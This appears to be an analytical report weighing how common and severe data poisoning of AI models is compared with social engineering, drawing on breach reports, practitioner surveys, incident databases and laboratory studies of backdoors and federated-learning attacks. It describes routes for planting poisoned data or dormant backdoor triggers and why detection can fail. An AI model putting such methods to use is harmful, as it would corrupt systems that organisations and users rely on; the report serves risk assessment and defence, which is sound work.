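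Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors. Social engineering was the main pattern in 16% of them. Attackers first got in through phishing in 16% of breaches and through pretexting, in which an attacker invents a situation to win someone's trust, in 6%. Exploiting software flaws was more common, at 31%. People played some part in 62% of breaches, but that figure covers much more than deception.

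Successful deception can be expensive for companies. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on an IBM study of 602 breached organisations. Attackers used voice or text-message phishing in 17% of the attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million. They impersonated help-desk staff or used similar tricks in 13%, at an average of $5.23 million.

AI's contribution to social engineering is harder to measure. UNICRI's *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, claims that criminals no longer need language, design or programming skills because chatbots can write flawless text and produce professional-looking websites. This claim plausibly describes what the tools can do, but it doesn't measure how many more people they deceive. A controlled experiment could measure that by randomly sending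 people messages written by humans or by AI and comparing how many complied. Verizon's figures from phishing simulations, in which organisations test people with harmless imitations, compare channels rather than human and AI authorship. The typical success rate was 40% higher for voice calls, text messages and similar channels than for email, though the sample of campaigns outside email was small, at 35.

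PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that in 2025 the FBI separately counted complaints mentioning AI for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, mostly from investment scams. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, and they accounted for about 1% of the losses from that crime. The true share could be much higher, because the recipient of a well-written email can't tell whether AI wrote it.

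Phishing complaint totals do not show a simple effect of better writing tools. Complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but those from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A shift that large may partly reflect changes in how people report fraud or how the FBI classifies it.

Neither the FBI nor Verizon gives a comparable figure for poisoning. Poisoning is not among the FBI's crime types, so a victim would have to file a complaint under another heading, such as malware or "other". Verizon calls an incident a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. A poisoned spam filter that lets spam through discloses no data, so it would not count as a breach. Of the victims described earlier, only ByteDance has put a price on its losses, and it is unclear whether its intern poisoned a model or merely stopped other people's programs. The total cost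 of poisoning could be very small, or part of it could be recorded under other categories.

### How experts ranked the two

In February 2019, before much of this evidence existed, Caldwell and his team at University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government to rate possible crimes involving AI over the next 15 years. ZDNet's *Evil AI* reports that the team ranked tailored phishing among the crimes of high concern and data poisoning among those of moderate concern.

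The participants judged each crime on four qualities: the harm it would do, the criminal's gain, how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers standardised the ratings and combined them as

threat score = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + criminal gain).

A crime therefore ranked high only if it was both likely to succeed and damaging. A frequent nuisance that scored 2 for likelihood and 0 for impact would receive a threat score of 0, the same as a rare disaster that scored 0 and 2. We can't tell from poisoning's moderate rank alone whether its likelihood or its impact kept it from ranking higher. The participants also had to spread the crimes along a bell-shaped scale, with few places at either end, so "moderate" is relative to the other crimes on the list. Disrupting systems controlled by AI was another crime of high concern, and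 poisoning is one possible way to do that.

A survey by Mirsky and colleagues supports the high rank for phishing but is less informative about poisoning. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), they identified 33 ways attackers could use AI and asked experts from universities, industry and government about the danger to organisations. Social engineering was among the top three groups, alongside developing exploits and gathering information. Respondents from universities and industry generally considered impersonation the biggest threat. The survey did not directly compare social engineering with poisoning, because it covered attacks that use AI and poisoning is an attack on AI itself.

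Both exercises recorded what experts expected at the time, and their concern about social engineering has held up well. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* concludes that the predictions for all three leading groups came true. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* reports that the Alan Turing Institute has found a "substantial acceleration" in AI-enabled crime, particularly financial crime, phishing and romance scams.

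Most of the change in poisoning has been in laboratories. The London group met before researchers showed that they could get their own content into image collections by buying expired domains, or that 250 documents could backdoor a language model of any size they tested. The same experts might now call poisoning more achievable. But the strongest evidence from the field, on antivirus products and spam filters, is older than the workshop. Maras (2026) states in *AI crime* that criminals have poisoned the data used to train language models, but the statement adds little to the evidence because it names no case.

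### Deceiving the people who handle the data

Some attacks would be both poisoning and social engineering. For example, a criminal could pose as the client of a labelling company and email its workers new instructions to mark a certain kind of malicious file as harmless. Even if the workers followed the instructions carefully, a manager who checked whether they agreed with one another would find nothing wrong, because they all received the same false rule. The criminal would also gain control of the labels, which outsiders usually lack.

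A stranger could similarly spend months correcting small errors in a public dataset, win the maintainer's trust and then contribute poisoned examples. If the stranger used their real name, an identity check would not help, but checking the examples might. In the labelling company example, the files could all be genuine, and the simplest defence would be to phone the client.

A criminal can also gain access by deceiving an employer. North Korea reportedly sent out thousands of people to get remote IT jobs under false pretences, and the FBI identified dozens of companies that had been deceived. Some of these workers used their access to copy confidential data. The FBI does not report that any of them altered training data or a model, but a person hired this way could have much the same access as the intern at ByteDance.

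When an attacker uses a lie to get data or a model changed, it makes sense to call the lie social engineering and the change poisoning, and to count both. An incident record that allows only one cause would probably list the phishing email, since investigators often look first for how an intruder got in. Some poisoning could therefore go uncounted, though no known case shows that it has.

### The Pravda network

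The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, raises a different classification problem. An AI system may pass the network's propaganda on to readers who never visit its sites. According to Hershkovitz, the network has placed some of its material in language editions of Wikipedia, where AI systems may retrieve it as well as train on it.

ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, reports that a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. It adds that later research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network. ExecutiveGov presents both findings, along with the 250-document experiment, as examples of how attackers can corrupt AI data, but these two findings are not evidence of data corruption.

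A chatbot that cites a web page has most likely just looked it up. The citations therefore suggest that the network's material gets into answers through retrieval, and they are not evidence that the chatbot was trained on it. They also don't show that the chatbot presented the propaganda as true, because it could have cited a page to refute it.

Researchers could test whether the material had affected training by turning off the chatbot's web search and asking about false claims that originated on the network's sites. If the model repeated them, live retrieval could not be the reason, though the model might have learned the claims from other sites that copied them. Finding the network's pages in a developer's training data would not show that they changed the model. The most convincing test would compare two models trained on data that differed only in whether it included those pages, but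 few people outside the developers could afford to run it.

On this evidence, the network has had some success at getting its websites into deployed chatbots' answers, but has at most attempted to poison their training.

### Whether the victim has to believe anything

Hershkovitz contrasts poisoning in general with ordinary influence operations, which depend on people seeing manipulated content such as fake accounts or deepfakes. He argues that poisoning "does not need to persuade the end user directly", because it works through systems that summarise, classify or recommend information for the user. The user may never see the original material.

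An attacker who poisons a system that acts on its own clearly doesn't have to persuade anyone. A poisoned malware detector lets a malicious file through whatever the customer believes, and a backdoored agent can run a command before anyone reads it. The difference from social engineering is less clear when a chatbot repeats a political claim, because the reader can still doubt the claim and the propagandist still has to persuade them. But the claim now appears to come from the chatbot, and a reader who would distrust a pro-Russian website may trust the same sentence from an assistant that has been right about everything else that day.

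Hershkovitz also points out that people and AI systems increasingly depend on the same sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. That weakens the best defence against ordinary fraud, checking with someone else. A house buyer who receives a false email can phone the title company, and the sender does not control the answer. But an analyst who checks a chatbot's claim on Wikipedia may be reading the page the chatbot learned it from.

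## What surveys and incident records show about frequency

The FBI and Verizon do not count poisoning, but several surveys have asked organisations about it, with very different results. A 2025 poll found that 26% of organisations had suffered data poisoning within a year. IBM's figures from the same year imply a rate of about 2% among organisations that had already had a data breach, the only ones it surveyed.

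### Interviews and small surveys

At Microsoft, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them cybersecurity firms, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They went through a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, and backdoors, a separate item on the list, received four. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation had only one.)

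This question was about possible damage, so the ten votes are not reports of attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggested that the fame of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, might explain the votes, and one financial firm mentioned Tay. A security analyst at another organisation said its main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many of the organisations might not have known if someone had poisoned their models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

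Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, did ask about experience. They surveyed 139 practitioners, whom they found mostly through direct messages and online communities. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that they had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system, and the researchers asked these people to describe what had happened:

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
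|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

One of the two poisoning replies was vague. The other described training-data labellers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check either account. Two of 139 participants is 1.4%, or 7.9% if all nine unclear replies were also about poisoning. The participants weren't a random sample, so neither figure is a good estimate for industry as a whole.

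The survey also shows how easily people can mistake something else for poisoning. One participant described a malware detector that performed worse than its predecessor because one family of malware dominated its training data. This looked rather like an attack, but a badly configured filter had caused it. The researchers also included a made-up threat, training data that deletes the model after training, to see how people would respond. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

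A newer study adds little on frequency. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) covers 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, and 15 students. Five of the professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but a vulnerability may never lead to an attack. Eight had worked with neural networks, and five of those eight thought an attacker might poison the training data with a large amount of malicious material. The students took part in a test of teaching methods that included an exercise in poisoning a bakery's chatbot.

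### The claim that a quarter of organisations were poisoned

*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) found that 26% of respondents reported AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. The market research firm Censuswide conducted the poll for IO, which sells compliance software, and surveyed 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* presented this share of respondents as a share of companies.

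The sample was large enough that, if Censuswide had chosen the respondents at random, chance alone would have moved the result by less than two percentage points. It is much less clear what the respondents meant by their answers. According to IO's press release, 26% of organisations had "fallen victim" to hackers who corrupt the data that trains AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine described data poisoning as an attack in which someone seeks to interfere with training data, which would include failed attempts. Muncaster's account of the method mentions neither a check on the answers nor a request for a description like the one Grosse and colleagues made.

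Some of the poll's other results make the figure hard to believe. More respondents reported poisoning than ransomware (19%) or social engineering (21%). The comparison with social engineering is a little unfair because phishing was a separate item, at 30%. But it would be surprising if more companies had noticed poisoning than ransomware, which is hard to overlook, since a poisoned model may pass all its tests. About 79% of respondents said their organisation had adopted AI or similar technology in the past year. If all the victims were among them, attackers had poisoned the systems of one adopter in three, including many that presumably used a model trained by somebody else and had no training data to inspect.

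The answers about fines also look too high. In the poll, 71% said their organisation had been fined in the past year for a data breach or for breaking data protection rules. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which covered only breached organisations, found that 32% of breaches led to a fine. IO's question also covered violations without a breach, but that seems unlikely to explain a rate more than twice as high. Security staff could look up whether their company had been fined, whereas poisoning is hard to detect, so if their answers about fines are unreliable, their answers about poisoning are probably even less reliable.

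A simple formula shows how much error it would take to produce the result. If every real victim says yes, then

share reporting poisoning = true share + (1 − true share) × share of non-victims who say yes by mistake.

For the true share to be 2%, about 24% of the non-victims would have had to say yes. Careless answers alone probably wouldn't produce that many, but a widespread misunderstanding could, for example if people counted prompt injection, false search results or bad data as poisoning. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only five of the 24 people who reported a circumvention clearly described an attack on machine learning, and the researchers learned this only because they had asked for details. The IO figure isn't good evidence that attackers poisoned data at a quarter of organisations, though it may be a fair measure of how many security staff think something has gone wrong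 with their AI data.

### IBM's breach reports

IBM asked a narrower question and got a much lower answer. According to Piracy Monitor (2025), a trade site, the 2025 study covered 600 breached organisations, and researchers interviewed 3,470 security and business leaders with first-hand knowledge of the breaches. Of these organisations, 13% reported a security incident involving an AI model or application that led to a breach, and 15% of that group named data poisoning as a type of incident. The share of all organisations in the study was therefore

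0.13 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02, or about 12 organisations out of 600.

Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches in the same study, or about 96 organisations. Phishing was roughly eight times as common as poisoning, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 machine-learning practitioners | The participant's own description of an incident | 1.4% |
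| Muncaster | 3,001 information security staff | A report of "AI data poisoning" in the past 12 months | 26% |
| IBM (2025) | 600 breached organisations | Poisoning as part of an AI incident that led to a data breach | About 2% |

IBM's figure is the best of the three for organisations because the people interviewed knew the incidents well, but it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because, like Verizon's figures, it leaves out poisoning that exposes no data, and because another 8% of the organisations were unsure whether their breach involved an AI security incident. Many were also unlikely to detect poisoning, as only 30% thoroughly validated their training data and 32% regularly audited their models. In the IO poll, by contrast, 86% of respondents said they were prepared to deal with data poisoning. IBM's figure could be too high for organisations in general because every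 organisation in its sample had suffered a breach, and the general rate is presumably lower. IBM (2025) cautioned that organisations with an AI-related breach were a small part of the sample.

The next year's study found many more attacks on AI, but IBM's announcements do not give a separate figure for poisoning. IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of 602 breached organisations had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised software connected to the AI system and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that the most expensive types of incident were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. If poisoning still made up 15% of AI incidents, about 3% of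 the organisations would have reported it. But that share could easily have changed, so the growth in AI breaches is not evidence that poisoning became more common.

### Poisoning in the incident databases

Incident databases record individual cases, so a reader can at least see what each entry is about. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data* reproduces the part of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue that covers this technique. In a copy dated 19 May 2026, it has three case studies, two labelled as incidents and one as an exercise:

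| Case study | Date in the catalogue | Label | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 2016 | Incident | Offensive posts in public, but not necessarily poisoning |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | 2020 | Incident | At most an attempt in the field |
| Expired domains in image collections | 2024 | Exercise | Success in a laboratory |

MITRE's list omits two cases that are better documented than the ransomware case: the doctored files that made Microsoft's antivirus product block genuine software, and the false reports sent to Gmail. It also omits Trend Micro's container scenario, which the company calls data poisoning. The count therefore depends on which cases people submit and how MITRE classifies them. Attacks on finished models may be listed under other techniques, so the total of three is not a count of model poisoning either.

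Sources disagree on how many case studies the ATLAS catalogue contains. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for reporting AI security incidents, lists 31 in a table updated to July 2026, while Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42. Trend Micro already gave 31 in 2025, so the lower number may be out of date. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", but the catalogue labels the expired domains case an "exercise". CyberDefenders also reports that MITRE changed the catalogue on 27 May 2026, eight days after the date of the copy counted here.

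The AI Incident Database is much larger, with more than 1,500 entries by July 2026, but there does not seem to be a published count of its poisoning cases. Searching it for "poisoning" would give a misleading count. Bieringer and colleagues cite an entry on "search engine poisoning", which need not involve training data, and the database also covers PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. Most entries would need sorting by hand, because the database includes accidents and unethical uses of AI as well as attacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024. Removing duplicates and matching incidents to the 47 AI vendors in the study left 320, which still covered many kinds of failure.

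Even a complete count would cover only public incidents. Bieringer and colleagues found that most of these databases rely on media articles instead of reports from victims. They expect this to change as reporting becomes mandatory, for example under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of some general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A company that fine-tunes a small model for its own customers may have no such duty. Bieringer and colleagues' definition of an AI security incident requires actual harm, which would exclude a failed attempt to poison a model. Some cases may be known only to specialists. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) announced a scheme for sharing incident details within a community after removing sensitive information.

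### How much silence proves

None of the public records described so far documents a successful real-world attack on a language model that a company fine-tuned for itself. There may have been no such attacks, or they may have gone undetected or unreported. Poisoned models can pass ordinary tests, and staff may never suspect an attack because a wrong answer caused by poisoning looks much like any other. Companies that do find a poisoned model often don't have to tell anyone.

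Some arithmetic with assumed numbers shows how many attacks could stay hidden. Suppose each successful attack has the same chance, *p*, of becoming public, whatever happens to the others. The chance that none of *n* attacks becomes public is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, 298 attacks could take place before complete silence became less than 5% likely:

| Chance that a successful attack becomes public | Attacks that could occur before silence became less than 5% likely |
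|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The chances of discovering each attack may also not be independent. If an attacker used the same trigger against many companies, a security firm that found it in one model could search for it in others and might expose the whole campaign. A lack of reported attacks would then be stronger evidence than the table suggests. It would be weaker evidence if a few attacks were easy to discover and most were almost impossible.

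These numbers are upper limits, not estimates. An empty record is compatible with 298 hidden attacks, but it is more likely if there were none. If *p*, the chance that an attack is recorded, is 1%, the chance of an empty record is 90% after 10 attacks and 5% after 300, so an empty record is good evidence for the smaller number. If *p* is 0.1%, the chances are 99% and 74%, and an empty record is only weak evidence for the smaller number. The harder poisoning is to detect, the weaker the evidence that its absence from the records provides that it is rare. But difficulty of detection is not evidence that poisoning is common. That claim needs other support, such as evidence that attackers have easy access to training data and a reason to poison it.

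The evidence on whether outsiders have the access they need for an attack is mixed. Participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues who explained why poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said, in 14 replies, that outsiders could not reach the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) similarly suggests that practitioners worry little about attacks because companies do give outsiders little access to their models, which leaves little to attack. These practitioners may have overlooked some routes, such as the labellers in the one detailed report of poisoning. Both studies also date from before or around the time that many companies began fine-tuning language models on public datasets, which gives outsiders more ways to reach training data.

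An attack that makes a product block genuine software or empties customers' accounts is much more likely to become public than one that slightly biases a model in favour of one supplier. The lack of public cases is therefore a reason to doubt that highly destructive poisoning of company models is common, but a much weaker reason to doubt that subtle poisoning is common.

Testing a random sample of models would be more informative than another poll. If investigators examined 300 randomly chosen company models with a method that finds half of all backdoors, and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of such models contained a backdoor. It would be difficult to get 300 companies to hand over their models and to confirm that the method finds half of all backdoors.

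## Why researchers disagree about timing and severity

Researchers have no random sample of company models to test, so they have to judge the danger of poisoning from laboratory results, a few field cases and what they know about attackers. They reach very different conclusions, partly because they disagree about facts, such as how easily an outsider can get material into training data, and partly because they start from different questions. A national security analyst wants to know what a hostile state could do, while the head of a company's security team wants to know what criminals will try this year.

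### Three views of the danger

Hershkovitz takes the most alarmed view. He calls poisoning a practical way to contaminate the information that institutions depend on, and advises officials responsible for government AI systems to assume that some poisoning will happen. He thinks it is often easier to start than a conventional cyber operation, because the attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect training data for future models. He also worries that a state could plant a backdoor in peacetime and leave it dormant until a crisis. His memorandum is part of a project on foreign influence supported by Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, which may explain why he focuses on what an enemy could do.

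Anthropic, which helped run the 250-document experiment, takes a middle position. It thinks poisoning might be more practical than people had believed, but calls it "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Anthropic published the result despite acknowledging that it could encourage attackers. It argued that defenders need to know about attacks they had thought impossible, and that attackers would gain less because their main problem was getting material into the training data.

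*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on attacking machine learning has drifted away from what attackers do. (Gradients are the calculations researchers use to find the most effective way to fool a model.) Its authors, several of whom worked at technology companies, accept that the attacks work, but they think attackers choose the easiest method that works and companies defend against whatever is most likely. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who pointed out that detectors already missed many attacks that were more common and asked, "why prioritize this one?" Berlin's remark and the paper's case studies are about evasion, so they support a general expectation about attackers but do not measure poisoning.

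People who disagree about the danger of poisoning usually disagree about whether one or more of six conditions hold. For poisoning to be both imminent and severe, a few poisoned examples must be enough to change a model's behavior, an attacker must be able to get them into the training data, and their effect must survive later training. Defenders must also fail to notice the poisoning, attackers must have no easier way to get the same result, and a successful attack must do great harm.

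### Whether a few examples are enough

The laboratory results on pretraining and fine-tuning support this premise fairly well. But Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules than to make them write gibberish. Hu and colleagues planted a harmful command through pretraining data, but they used far more than 250 documents. The minimum number of pretraining documents needed to produce most harmful behaviours is unknown.

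A high average success rate can also hide targets that are very hard to poison. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make an image classifier mistake each of 100 pictures of aeroplanes for each of nine other things, such as a bird or a ship. They poisoned 1% of the training images with changes too small for a person to see, left the labels correct, and ran each of the 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials and 17% worked in three or fewer.

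Xu and colleagues could predict which pictures would resist. They trained clean models and measured how consistently the models recognised each picture:

consistency = correct predictions of the picture ÷ (*M* × *N*),

where *M* is the number of models, each trained from a different random starting point, and *N* is the number of passes through the training data, with one prediction after each pass. With 100 models and 40 passes, each score summarises 4,000 predictions. Attacks on the least consistently recognised pictures succeeded 94% of the time on average. For the most consistently recognised ones, the average fell as low as 47%, depending on which wrong answer the attacker wanted.

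Another of their measures needs only a trained, unpoisoned model. It measures how large a single change to the model's weights must be, in the direction that favours the attacker's answer, for the model to give that answer. A company could use either measure to find its most vulnerable inputs without poisoning anything.

An attacker who can choose among many targets will pick an easy one, so the average understates the danger from that attacker. It overstates the danger from a criminal who needs one particular program to pass a malware detector if that program is a hard target. Xu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the training data and the model's design, and cite earlier work in which such attacks became much weaker without that knowledge. They left out backdoors because the difficulty of planting one depends largely on the trigger.

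### Getting examples in and making them last

Hershkovitz emphasises how many routes into training data are open, while Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is access rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the data could simply make the page longer. Lengthening the page may work less well than it sounds, because Souly and colleagues found a backdoor harder to plant when many poisoned examples fell into the same training step, which might happen to the pieces of a single long page.

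Both views of how easily attackers can get data into a training set have some support. Carlini and colleagues studied expired domains that offered cheap access to image collections, but Graf and colleagues found that few comments on random web pages would reach a training set. Access also depends on the attacker. A contractor who supplies a company's fine-tuning data can be nearly certain that the company will use it, unlike a stranger who writes on the public web.

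The evidence is just as divided on whether poisoning survives post-training, which removed most of the planted preference for one company but left Hu's command-line backdoor in place.

### Federated learning as a test case

Critics often say that researchers assume attackers have too much access. Federated learning, in which participants send model updates to a central server, is a good setting for testing this criticism because an attacker's access can be expressed as a share of the participating devices, and those devices have a price.

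*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that studies of leading attacks assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The paper proposed much lower limits. An attacker who only feeds false data to devices might reach 0.1% of them. One who breaks into devices and alters the updates they send can do more damage with each, but might reach only 0.01%. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but also had an interest in finding them safe.

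They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 devices and tested attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. The table shows their headline results when the server had no defence and simply averaged the updates:

| Task | Accuracy without an attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Recognising objects in images | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
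| Classifying shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even undefended systems are highly robust. Their results for false data support this, but altered updates lowered accuracy by nine or ten percentage points on two of the three tasks. Elsewhere, the paper reports a loss of only about two points for altered updates on the handwriting task, so the true effect is unclear. They write that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company, because a rival could benefit and the company might never learn that its model could have been better. By that standard, most of the table's losses from altered updates are serious.

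The undefended systems held up partly because the server asked only a few devices to take part in each round of training. If a share *c* of the devices is compromised and the server picks *n* at random from a very large number, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*.

If 0.01% of devices are compromised and each training round picks 50 devices, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is 0.5% per round. The simulations picked 25 to 50 devices, but Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may pick up to 5,000, which raises the chance to 39%. One compromised device can ruin an undefended model, because the attacker can make its update as large as they like. Large systems without a defence may therefore be more exposed than the simulated ones.

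A simple defence solves most of this problem. The server shrinks any update that exceeds a set size, so no single device can change the model much. With this or a more elaborate defence, the attacks usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of the devices were compromised. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against false data.

The share of devices an attacker could realistically control also depends on the size of the system. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could buy suitable phones for about $25 each. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, not including pay for anyone hired to run them, while 1% of the phones in a service with 10,000 users would cost $2,500.

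*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors, which Shejwalkar's team did not. It simulated 100 devices and an undefended server that picked ten of them at random each round. In the paper's practical setting, the devices had uneven data, different computing power and unreliable connections. The researchers tried six published attacks and averaged each one's success over the last tenth of training, because the final round's result might be a lucky peak.

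Several attacks that worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unreliable under practical ones. On a set of hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others did poorly. On shopping records, another attack often succeeded only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, a drop that a company would probably notice. But several attacks still worked well on images and text. Compromising more devices did not always make an attack stronger.

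Chen and colleagues sometimes overstate how hard an attack is. They calculate that a device with a 10% chance of being selected for each round has a 0.001% chance of taking part in five rounds in a row, and they call such a sustained attack almost impossible. That figure is correct for one device, but an attacker who controlled ten of the 100 devices, the most Chen and colleagues consider practical, would have a 67% chance of getting at least one into any given round and about a 13% chance of doing so five times in a row.

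The two teams also disagree about what is practical. Chen's attackers controlled 1% to 10% of the devices, at least ten times the limits that Shejwalkar's team proposed, so the backdoors that worked might fail in a system with a billion phones. The criticism that experiments are unrealistic is well supported for attacks meant to degrade a large system with a basic defence, but weaker for backdoors and for small systems. A system may not have even a basic defence, since 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms in Chen's comparison list no protection against poisoning, though some are only research simulators.

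### Whether defenders would notice

Anthropic argues that defenders have the advantage because they can examine the data after the attacker has committed to it. Hershkovitz argues that attackers have the advantage because they can often do harm cheaply, while defenders have to pay for detection, checking and repair. Both can be right, because moving last helps a defender who knows what to look for, but searching a huge dataset for an unknown trigger is expensive.

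Anthropic's argument also applies better to the developer than to its customers, who usually can't inspect the training data. An attacker who has planted a dormant backdoor still makes the last move, by choosing when to use the trigger.

Attackers also have trouble observing how a system behaves. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" machine-learning systems, whose ordinary users may not know whether anything has changed, when it changed or why. Facebook's spam defences are an example, because their verdict depends on several layers and may arrive late, so someone who poisoned one layer might never find out whether the attack had worked. This makes the attack less attractive, but it does not help the company detect poisoning that has already happened.

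### Whether attackers have something cheaper

The slides for a 2023 talk by Apruzzese and colleagues describe a search for sophisticated attacks in the field. The researchers found no real incidents in the AI Incident Database in which attackers had used gradients or specially calculated inputs. They then turned to a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined some of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) mentions cropping, masking and stretching logos among these tricks, and advises people who test AI systems to try simple attacks first.

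This sample includes only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. The slides' closing answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Researchers could compare attacks more fairly if they reported how much money and working time each one takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's working time. In a contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 attempts but submitted its solution last, whereas the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. An attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

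Shejwalkar and colleagues argue similarly that, in federated learning, anyone who controlled enough phones to poison a shared model could use the same phones to steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or demand ransoms. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies this reasoning to published cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue. It counted a case as real only if it happened outside academia and against the wishes of the organisation concerned, and the attacker meant harm. Many of the supposedly real cases did not qualify, and in some the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

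Criminals' preference for simple methods is a good reason to doubt that they will soon use elaborate poisoning. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that they will use simple poisoning, such as the false reports sent to Gmail and the doctored files sent to antivirus companies. Like those attacks, the 250-document attack doesn't require gradients.

The attacker's goal also affects whether a cheaper method exists. A thief can use phishing, but a propagandist would have to compare poisoning with running websites or fake accounts, and could use the same text for all three.

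### How much harm success would do

Hershkovitz warns that poisoning could distort intelligence assessments, military targeting, financial monitoring and disease surveillance. None of his four main cases shows harm on that scale. Such harm may still occur, but for now his estimate of severity depends on hypothetical scenarios.

Apruzzese and colleagues give a reason to expect less harm. A model is usually one part of a larger system, and an attacker who fools the model may still have to get past the rest of the system. For instance, the early layers of Facebook's spam system block attacks that require many attempts.

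This protection is weaker when a company lets an agent act without approval, and it does little to limit how far a backdoor spreads if thousands of companies build on the same pretrained model.

### A forecast nobody could properly check

Past forecasts were too imprecise to show whose judgement to trust. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, for example, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) by 2022.

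Taken literally, Gartner's prediction was almost certainly wrong. Exploiting software flaws is one of the main ways into any computer system, and attackers got in that way in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report. For Gartner to be right, attacks on machine learning would have had to be about that common in 2022, and the surveys and incident records don't suggest they were.

If Gartner meant only attacks on AI systems, the percentage depends on what counts as one. A stolen password that opens an AI company's storage might count, and so might a prompt that makes a chatbot swear. No complete list of such attacks existed in 2022, so nobody could have calculated the percentage. Gartner's prediction also combined three methods, so it could have come true without a single case of poisoning.

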